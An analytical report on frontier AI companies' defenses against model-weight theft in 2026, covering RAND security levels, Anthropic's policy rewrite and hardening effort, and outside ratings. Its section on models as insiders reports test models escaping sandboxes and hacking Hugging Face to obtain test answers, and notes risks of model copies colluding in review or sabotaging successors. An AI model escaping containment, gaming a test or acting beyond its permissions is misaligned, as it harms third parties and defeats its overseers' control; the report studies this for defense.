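The attacks that defenders saw in 2026 were less impressive than what AI had done in tests. On November 24, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. These attacks were faster and cheaper, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect. Good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

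This is good evidence about ordinary criminals but weaker evidence about states, because the NCSC could count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and a state that wants an AI company's weights has good reason to avoid detection. The agency also warned that future tools might put more emphasis on stealth.

A week later, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, particularly those that don't meet basic government standards. It cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. The agency still recommended familiar measures, such as taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, but it wanted updates installed within hours instead of days. KBY Technologies reported that the agency also said a risk analysis from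 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

### What AI does for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said government teams were finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, which runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Each fix leaves every attacker, including states, with one fewer flaw to exploit.

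An AI company has an extra advantage because it can use its best model months before anyone else. If its security team gets each model three months before release, as Hobbhahn proposed, and open models take another 4 to 7 months to catch up, the team has 7 to 10 months to find and fix flaws before criminals can look for them with equally good tools. This head start helps only if the company installs the fixes promptly, and it doesn't protect against bribed employees. The company has no such lead over a state that has a comparable model.

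The NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because systems that defend a network on their own aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Attackers can tolerate an AI that fails nine times out of ten, but companies can't let a defensive AI keep shutting down healthy systems.

### The model as an insider

AI companies also have to protect themselves against their own models. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, without safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. They were active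 on the internet for several days before OpenAI realized, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Anthropic then checked its own tests and disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained access to real systems in three incidents. On August 4, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

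In these incidents, models reached outside systems from test environments, but no outsider obtained a copy of a model's weights.

The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment. In Anthropic's three cases, an outside tester had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models didn't need to escape. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Better software would have helped in OpenAI's case, but checking the connection would have been enough in Anthropic's.

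Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the setup of the test environment, when it needed several. RAND's SL3 already requires two layers of defense around the weights. Anthropic has since added monitoring that can stop a test in real time and a wider program to harden its systems. Besides theft, it now counts the risks that its own models hack their way out and that attackers use AI models to break in.

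A model resembles an insider because it has legitimate access to code and computers, but some of the usual precautions don't work on it. A company can't check a model's background by interviewing former colleagues. If two copies of the same model review each other's code, they may share the same blind spot or cooperate, so their approval is less reliable than approval from two independent people. Limits on outbound data and restricted permissions work against both people and models.

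Security professionals disagree about how hard containment will be. The Center for AI Safety expects it to take years, while AI's abilities grow much faster. Several experts interviewed or quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established controls can manage most of the danger. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw no chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves out and run elsewhere, because they need supercomputers that exist almost only in data centers. This is a good argument that a model won't spread across home computers, but a state has data centers and could run a copy that a model helped it steal.

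### Why unreleased models need the strongest protection

The models in the OpenAI incident show why a company cannot base its security only on the models it sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most dangerous models are probably ones the public never sees, including models more capable than those released, versions without safeguards, models that researchers have trained to misbehave, and models with access to the systems that train their successors.

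The essay recommends that companies list all their internal models and assess each one's abilities, its access, and the harm a thief could do with it. By default, any model more dangerous than the company's best public one would get protection strong enough to stop OC4 attackers. The essay estimates that companies are at roughly SL3, so this would be one level higher. Starting with a few internal models would also let a company try out strict rules before imposing them on everyone.

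OpenAI's rule for Critical models partly follows this principle, since it also covers unreleased models. But a company may never test an internal variant thoroughly enough to learn that it is Critical, and a variant can be more dangerous than any model on sale without reaching that threshold.

The argument is strongest for models more capable than the released ones. It is weaker for a version of a released model that differs only in having no safeguards, because someone who steals the released model's weights can usually train its safeguards away. Guarding the version without safeguards at SL4 would therefore achieve little if the released version stayed at SL3.

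### Do the levels of 2025 still mean the same?

RAND's security levels still work as goals, since a company can still aim to stop the attackers Hobbhahn had in mind when he asked for SL4. But the measures on RAND's 2024 lists now give less protection, and the loss probably differs by level.

AI hacking has probably weakened SL3 the most, because SL3 relies heavily on software and on noticing intruders. Stein-Perlman favored it in August 2025 mainly as protection against criminals. By mid-2027, criminals may have an open model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies may then need some of RAND's SL4 measures, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, to stop them.

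SL4 and SL5 should hold up better, because they rely more on isolation and hardware. An egress limit slows a skilled attacker as much as an unskilled one, provided the hardware enforcing it has no flaw. But if AI lets 100 state hackers do work that used to take several hundred, a state's routine operations move closer to OC5, and SL4's protections may no longer stop them.

Nobody has published a test of an AI attacker against a complete SL4 system, so it is unknown how much AI hacking lowers a company's effective security level. For a company that fully meets SL3, the drop is probably less than one level so far, because few of the attacks seen in 2026 needed anything beyond known weaknesses. The drop will probably grow in 2027 as open models improve. A company that claims SL4 in 2027 should have tested its defenses against skilled people using that year's best models, since completing RAND's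 2024 list would no longer be enough.

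## What the companies did about security in 2026

Anthropic had promised to protect its future models against states regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, while attackers were gaining better tools. In April, it moved many of its engineers to security work. Since February, it has also published security goals with target dates, so outsiders can compare its progress with its own forecasts of automated research.

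### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic's 2025 policy had promised to protect an AI that doubles the pace of AI progress against "state-level adversaries". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which replaced it on February 24, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against states is now one of the recommendations, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

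Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps this division. When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2, version 3.4 was still the current one. It contains these security measures:

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
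| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the AI | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete ambitious security research projects; record and analyze all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on all insiders, including the chief executive |

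Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 security whatever its competitors do. That standard does not cover attacks by state programs that specifically target the company, or by insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the model weights. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it will keep its protections rigorous but cannot promise they will work against future attackers. If AI keeps getting better at hacking, the company could therefore keep this commitment while its models became easier to steal.

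The policy does not mention SL5. For AI that automates research, it recommends preventing any group, even one backed by a leading state, from becoming much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. RAND designed SL4 to stop a state's standard operations, so SL4 would probably not prevent this if a state made the theft a top priority.

Anthropic leaves some room for a different security level. It says security should match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, whose members would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. By this standard, unless such a regime includes China, Anthropic would need protection against China's best operations, which is closer to SL5 than to SL4.

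### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one company paused to build protections and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) also quoted RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community, to show how hard the highest security levels would be for one company to reach.

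RAND's statement is a good reason not to promise to reach SL5 alone, but a weaker reason to drop SL4, because it is only about SL5. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, treat the abandoned ASL-4 security standard as equivalent to SL4. Anthropic never specified in its 2025 policy whether "state-level adversaries" included a state's top-priority operations. If the term did include them, RAND's statement applies to the old promise, but Anthropic could have narrowed the promise to SL4 instead of removing it.

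Anthropic also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of measuring what a model can do. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low. The tests don't show that the risk is high either, and laboratory trials take so long that better models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but few people find an uncertain result persuasive.

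Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 so that it would be easy to meet, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

### How GovAI and a critic judged the change

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, mostly because Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. They became more positive after studying the details. The old policy set a high standard but already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did less, so its promises had always been conditional. The new policy sets a lower standard, which Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

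They preferred that the company say honestly what it could do rather than make a promise it would not keep. They also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive protections.

However, they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. They thought it could at least have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

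The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the new policy left almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe but also decides what counts as a good argument. A company that badly wants to release a model, he argued, can always convince itself that the model is safe.

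Mowshowitz's objection is slightly overstated for security in general, because ASL-3 is still a fairly clear commitment. But it applies fully to protection against states, because the new policy doesn't require Anthropic to reach SL4 by any date or at any level of capability unless its competitors' behavior triggers a separate set of commitments.

The strictest of those commitments applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that can automate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, in line with its industry recommendations. Such evidence would be hard to get, because OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Another commitment requires Anthropic to match its competitors' protections, but only if every competitor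 with a similar model can make the same strong argument.

### Crossing the threshold in November

Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

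In its securities filing of November 10, Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about where the company's research is going, while the earlier statement is about a single model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold.

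Under the 2025 policy, a model that doubled the pace of progress would have needed at least ASL-4 security. The November decision might not have triggered this rule immediately, because it was about expected models. But Anthropic would have had to describe its defenses against states before it trained or deployed such a model. The current policy dropped the ASL-4 requirement, which might soon have applied. It requires Anthropic to complete its security research projects, monitor its own AI development and have outsiders review any heavily redacted report on the risks.

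The timing also fits Williams and Freund's point about incentives. Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold after doing so had become much less burdensome. This doesn't prove that it would have stayed silent under the old policy.

### The hardening effort that began in April

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its new Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company was quickly adding new computers and software, and its employees were using so many AI agents that older methods of controlling and monitoring access no longer worked well.

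The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

If the 150 engineers stayed for two to three months each, they did about 25 to 38 person-years of work, divided among security, reliability and privacy. RAND's SL4 calls for a permanent security team of about 100 people, which would do about 100 person-years a year. The effort was large for a company that wanted to release products, but it does not replace a permanent team.

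Anthropic reports these results:

- Fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. Someone who steals a login with standing access can use it at any time. If access is temporary, the thief may also have to get a request approved.
- The computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default. An intruder has to find or create an approved connection before sending anything out.
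- Internal services check each other's identity before they communicate, so an intruder who controls one machine cannot simply pose as a trusted service.
- Anthropic retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments in which its programs run, and monitors its machines in more detail.

Blocking traffic by default does not limit how much data can leave through approved connections, so an intruder who gets control of one could still use it to copy the weights. An egress limit would cap that data. Most of the measures on Anthropic's list are of the kind RAND expects at SL3 or below. SL4 would require special hardware at the most critical points. Anthropic may have stronger measures, since it keeps some details secret to avoid helping attackers.

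The reduction in standing access also shows why a company has to keep maintaining its security controls after installing them. A growing company keeps adding systems, and each one can give somebody new access. In October 2024, Anthropic said that its ASL-3 protections would replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access that another employee had to approve. It announced in May 2025 that it had put ASL-3 in place, yet it still had standing access to reduce in 2026. It may have met the earlier goal, because the new effort covered every system that contains weights or customer data, including access by automated programs.

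The effort did not cover the environments in which Anthropic and outside partners test models, and in July the company discovered that its models had reached real systems from those environments. Anthropic paused its tests of hacking ability on unreleased models and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It also had unreleased models make further attempts to escape the software that isolates them, a practice that began during the development of Claude Mythos Preview. In past internal tests, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems.

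### The moonshot projects

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers more ambitious work. The company does not treat the roadmap's goals as hard commitments, but says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to meet that goal. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the earlier wording of goals that the company has completed or changed.

On February 19, Anthropic promised to begin one to three "moonshot" security projects by April 1. These would explore unusual ways to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. It listed seven candidates:

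- a small research environment that imitates work under extreme security
- a study of whether confidential computing could protect a model throughout its development
- an assessment of AI tools that find and fix security flaws
- continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs
- a system in which everyone, including researchers, uses models without touching the weights
- software that learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything unusual
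- an attempt to identify the company's most valuable algorithmic insights and protect them better

By April 2, Anthropic had begun two projects. One was the research environment, which was to include isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security. The other, provable inference, was not among the seven candidates. The roadmap therefore contained no project aimed specifically at algorithmic insights, though the company could protect them in other ways and says elsewhere that it vets its staff strictly.

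The first stage of the research environment was a list of the necessary components, with preliminary cost and timing estimates. On May 5, Anthropic postponed the list from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted the same people to work on general hardening. It also said that, after early discussions, it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed."

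This doubt matters because RAND requires an isolated network for training at SL5. One to two years from May 2026 is May 2027 to May 2028. If Anthropic was right, it would not have such a network by early 2027, when it thinks its systems might automate research, and perhaps not by OpenAI's target date of March 2028.

Postponing the project was understandable, because better access controls help immediately against criminals and spies, while a mock environment protects nothing by itself. But isolated networks take the longest to build, and finding out what they need four and a half months later could delay the rest of the work.

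### What Anthropic had built by October

On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of both projects. It had built prototype environments and done its usual work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had also examined the parts that would take longest to change before it could work without outside connections, listed the controls it needed and started installing them. It had not focused on matching physical security, because it had prioritized other work.

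The missing physical security was part of the original goal, so calling the goal broadly achieved is generous. This is a small example of the self-grading that worried Williams and Freund, although Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. Researchers in the prototype may learn how much slower they work without an internet connection, but because of the gap they won't learn what it is like to leave their phones outside, wait for an escort or work only when a second authorized person is present. The October update does not say how much productivity the company lost.

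Anthropic now plans to put systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future." This is easier than isolating research, because people who only run a model don't need to change its code constantly. RAND similarly concluded in August that developers could use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running models. Anthropic's plan is consistent with the doubts it expressed in May about isolated networks, if those doubts were mainly about research and training.

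The second project is now called inference verification. Anthropic built a prototype that works on the systems serving its customers and checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. It also added digital signatures to all the text that passes between its models and its internal systems. The signatures have caught one extremely rare, harmless error.

This protects against sabotage, because if an attacker secretly replaced or altered a finished model, its answers would no longer match the approved weights. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on verification, reports that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. An auditor could use such proof to confirm that a company is running the model that outsiders tested.

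But inference verification does not stop anyone from copying the weights, because the copy would run on the thief's machines. It also cannot detect sabotage during training, such as poisoned training data, because the answers would still come from the approved weights.

### The goals for 2027

Anthropic's remaining security targets fall close to its date for automated research, or after it:

| Goal or forecast | Date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
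|---|---|---|
| List the components of a secure research environment | May 15, then September 30, 2026 | Broadly achieved, according to Anthropic |
| Build a prototype of inference verification | September 30, 2026 | Achieved, according to Anthropic |
| Record all critical AI development in one place and have AI look for threats | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| AI may automate or dramatically speed up top research teams | As soon as early 2027 | Forecast |
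| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open |

Meeting the January goal could help Anthropic catch a spy or a misbehaving AI. The records would have to be well protected, though, because a central account of everything the company does would also be useful to a thief.

Anthropic's July goal is to greatly harden its internal systems against theft and tampering. In October, it added the physical security of data centers and the security of the machines in them, because it is building more of its own sites. If "early 2027" means by the end of March, the deadline is at least three months later than the forecast and almost eight months after the November filing.

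Anthropic says it expects to complete most of its goals by the time its systems can automate research. Its examples include the moonshot projects and the central records, but not the July hardening goal.

Meeting the goal would also leave some improvements undone, because it covers only a strong majority of them, and Anthropic writes in the roadmap that security depends on the weakest link. Anthropic removed the moonshot goal in October without setting a new one, so the roadmap no longer has a dated goal for isolated networks.

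### The delay announced in November

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the release of its newest model by six weeks and limit employees' use of it. He said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei's reasons were that criminals might misuse the model or that it might take unauthorized actions such as hacking.

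A delay is expensive, so it is better evidence than a statement of concern that Anthropic takes these risks seriously. The delay does little to prevent theft, because a spy can steal the weights of an unreleased model. It might help indirectly if the security team uses the new model to find security flaws during the six weeks. Limiting employees' use of the model also leaves fewer accounts through which an intruder could reach it.

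Amodei also said Anthropic would try waiting two weeks before it uses a new model to train later ones. This would give the company time to notice a model that would sabotage its successors, though strict security might require a longer delay. He would like the government to be able to pause training until a developer has suitable safeguards. Such a rule could reduce the competitive disadvantage of strict security, because rivals would have to wait too.

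### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other companies also changed their policies or security in 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August. In the 2025 version, it had promised to halt development of any Critical model, such as Astra, until it had specified suitable security controls. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests it considered its safeguards sufficient. The release doesn't show which class of attacker those safeguards could stop.

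The closed-off office areas reported at OpenAI and Meta mainly protect conversations and research methods, while the weights are in data centers.

Google DeepMind revised its framework in April, about seven weeks after Anthropic's rewrite, and kept its recommendation of level 4 for AI that automates research. So it did not immediately follow Anthropic in the way Williams and Freund had feared, but it also had less to withdraw than Anthropic did, because it had always presented its levels as recommendations for the whole field.

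xAI's 2025 policy set no security level for AI that does research, so it gives outsiders no target against which to measure the company's later work.

### Staff, controls and outside tests

The companies' statements are evidence of different things. Staff numbers show how much a company is trying, and a list of controls shows what it says it has built. Only a test by someone else can show whether the controls stop a skilled attacker. Anthropic's statements from 2026 can be sorted this way:

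| Kind of evidence | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or money | About 150 engineers moved temporarily; 33 people hired for counterintelligence by mid-November | Shows effort, not protection |
| Controls | Less standing access; outbound traffic blocked by default; signed internal traffic | Anthropic's own description |
| Outside examination | Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with employee-like access; a planned METR review of the incidents in which models reached real systems | Not a test of whether a spy could steal the weights |

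Anthropic's description of the April effort includes staff numbers but not the budget, the number of accounts that lost access, or the number that kept it. The description would fit a cut from 1,000 accounts to 900 or from 1,000 to 50. For comparison, RAND suggests that only about 20 people should be able to copy the weights at SL3.

The most precise test result in the roadmap is about misuse. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for ways around the filters that block questions about biological weapons, and compared it with the best attempts by people who had competed for rewards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, and it needed one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it had set the standard for success in advance and reported the score. It has not published a comparable result for attempts to steal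 model weights.

Evaluators inside the company can notice problems that outsiders cannot, but they also give a spy more people to recruit or impersonate. The new policy also keeps the yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures, though a company could pass such a review with defenses that would not stop a state.

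## How outsiders rate the gap, and what the companies concede

Anthropic has published more about its security than its competitors, but its lists of controls do not show which attackers could still get through. Several outsiders have tried to estimate this by rating the companies on RAND's scale. Since 2025, most of them have put the leading companies close to SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

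### Estimates from 2024 and 2025

In a talk published on May 30, 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some others were much lower. She did not name the companies in each group, and she noted that none of this was public.

She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. RAND rules this out at SL2, so a company that allowed it did not fully meet that level. The year before, an engineer had taken more than 500 chip design documents even from Google, which she said most people regard as a leader in security. The documents contained know-how, not weights, so the case is weak evidence about how well Google protects its models.

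Her estimate was more favorable than one made a year earlier by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies. Gladstone had spoken with insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. The Washington Times (2024) summed up its findings by calling the security at some top companies "pitiful". The insiders knew their companies firsthand, but people who are worried about security may be more willing to talk about it than people who are satisfied.

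### What Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

Anthropic began publishing regular risk reports when it rewrote its safety policy. The February edition, *Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally. For each category of risk, Anthropic estimates the risk its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

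Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". Its summary lists two safeguards for that risk, monitoring how well its models do research and checking them for dangerous goals. It lists controls against the theft of weights only under the category of known chemical and biological weapons. The rating therefore seems to have depended mainly on the models' limited abilities. Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to fully automate research. The rating would not carry over to a model that could, even one guarded equally well. In November, Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected to build.

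The report describes weight security in about two pages near the end, after an appendix that Anthropic redacted completely. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the first half of 2026, discusses two of the controls described there. Anthropic uses "binary allowlisting", which lets a computer run only approved programs and which RAND first requires at SL4. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its systems, but it enforces the limit through the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. The difference matters against states, because an attacker with a zero-day in the network equipment might be able to switch the limit off.

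The essay still rated the leading companies at roughly SL3. A company can adopt some measures from a higher level without meeting that level, or even the one below it. The essay found some evidence that OpenAI was taking similar steps, but OpenAI had published less about them.

### Leaks and break-ins in 2026

Actual incidents are harder for a company to present favorably than a list of controls. The same essay describes three at Anthropic in the spring of 2026:

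- In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the Mythos Preview model before Anthropic meant to announce it.
- Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.
- In April, an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. This happened on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model.

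The author concluded that Anthropic's baseline security was low, which doesn't fit well with an industry rating of SL3. The incidents don't establish whether that rating is right, because being able to query a model is very different from copying its weights, and a company may guard its publishing system less carefully than its best model. But all three incidents involved ordinary mistakes with access and configuration, which RAND lists among the ways to get around a company's main defenses.

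OpenAI had a more informative test in July. Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into the company with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting program, which lets outsiders look for flaws and report them (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). The team took over two employee accounts, got into OpenAI's internal code and proposed a harmless change to prove it had access.

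*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), a forum post from December 6, uses this case to argue that a state could easily steal the companies' secrets. This is a fair inference for research methods, many of which are written down in code. Hacktron's team had three people, far fewer than a criminal syndicate on RAND's scale, and Harjas writes that security startups have broken into such companies within hours. A company that fully met RAND's third level for insights should have stopped them.

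The case is weaker evidence that an attacker could steal the weights. Hacktron found a way past OpenAI's outer defenses but did not test the inner ones. It did not show that it could get from the code to the weights or move terabytes out unnoticed. It also did not show that it could have sabotaged the code, because a proposed change still has to be approved.

### The Financial Times report of December 2026

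On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviewers had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. The reviewers warned that stolen copies of the companies' most advanced models could be misused catastrophically. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

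Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, was more definite. She said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she called well below what is needed against a state like China. She may have been describing the same reviews, so her statement may not be separate evidence.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on security. She said they could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

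Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterized the assessments, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Faisal mentions no similar objection from OpenAI. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Other news outlets describe the reviews differently:

- ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an account from an Israeli news site, has the reviews taking place "at" OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that the reviewers had inside access, contrary to what Anthropic said.
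- EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) describes RAND as the author of the standards and does not say who carried out the reviews.
- Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places the companies "at or below" SL3. Without the word "just", this could mean a much larger shortfall.

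Anthropic's statement is the most specific about who did the work and how, and the company would know whether it had let reviewers in. But it also has an interest in casting doubt on a poor rating. Even if Anthropic is right, the lack of access makes the rating less certain but doesn't show that it is too low. Outside reviewers could miss a defense that Anthropic keeps secret, but they could also miss an old copy of the weights on a badly guarded server.

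The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters because RAND designed that level to stop criminals. Some press coverage said the companies' defenses were good enough to keep criminals out, but that follows only if the companies have reached SL3. A company slightly below it may still have one gap that is enough to let a criminal group in.

The published ratings also give each company a single number, even though its security may differ between models. A company might guard its newest unreleased model, which a state would gain the most from stealing, far better than the released models it runs in many data centers.

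Rosen said better security would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and limit what employees can reach. She acknowledged that this could slow AI development. She also wanted the government to give companies specialized expertise and classified threat assessments. The government may need to improve its own work first. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that in July former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

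### A secret that the ratings do not cover

Two days before the newspaper's report, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt data. Mehta writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. According to ynet, American authorities said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread.

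A state that stole a method for breaking encryption might be able to read messages it had recorded years earlier. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. Such a method would take less work to exploit than stolen model weights, because a thief with the weights still needs computers to run the model and has to work out what to do with it.

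RAND's security levels for model weights don measure how well a company protects a secret mathematical method. Such a method may fit on a few pages, so it needs the same protection as an algorithmic insight. The Financial Times' ratings don't cover insights, and the Hacktron case suggests that a company's internal code can be easier to reach than its weights.

### What Anthropic conceded in August

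Anthropic had already admitted much of what the newspaper reported. According to Faisal, it wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine new zero-days as "out of scope" for its safeguards. It said that no leading developer, including Anthropic, met the necessary standard, and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

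Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had contained similar exclusions since May 2025. Calling an attack "out of scope" means only that the company did not design its safeguards to stop it, and a company could say this while still believing that nobody needs such protection yet. Anthropic went further by saying that its security was not good enough.

If Faisal's paraphrase is exact, the shortfall is also larger than Anthropic's safety policy suggests. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, and every top Claude model since has been at least as capable. In the policy, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 protection only for models that could help develop new kinds of weapons or automate research. Faisal may have combined two statements, one about the models ASL-3 covers and one about the security stronger models need. Mehta reports only that Anthropic called its measures insufficient against sophisticated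 insiders and state hackers who use advanced techniques.

The August admission shifts attention from the models to the defenses. In its February report, Anthropic could point to the limits of Opus 4.6 when it rated the risk from automated research as very low. That argument weakens as models improve, so the quality of the defenses matters more.

A company's admission of weakness is usually better evidence than its claims of strength, because the admission may worry customers and encourage attackers. But Anthropic also has reasons to make this one. It has argued since February that it cannot promise protection against states by itself, and the statement that nobody meets the standard supports that argument. Disclosing a risk also puts a company in a better legal position if the risk later leads to harm. These motives are a stronger reason to be cautious about what Anthropic said of its competitors,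 whose systems it cannot inspect, than about what it said of itself.

### How far the ratings and the concessions agree

| Date | Source | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Gladstone AI, in The Washington Times | "Pitiful" at some companies; no level given | Talks with company insiders |
| December 2024 | Dean, in the *AI 2027* security forecast | Level 2 for OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps 3 for Google | His own estimate |
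| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most finishing SL2 and moving into SL3; some much lower | Her own estimate |
| First half of 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Roughly SL3 | Author's judgment; cites public documents and reported incidents |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, as Faisal reports | Not good enough against states or sophisticated insiders; no level given | Inside knowledge |
| December 2026 | Financial Times, as Faisal reports | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Two unnamed people on security reviews |

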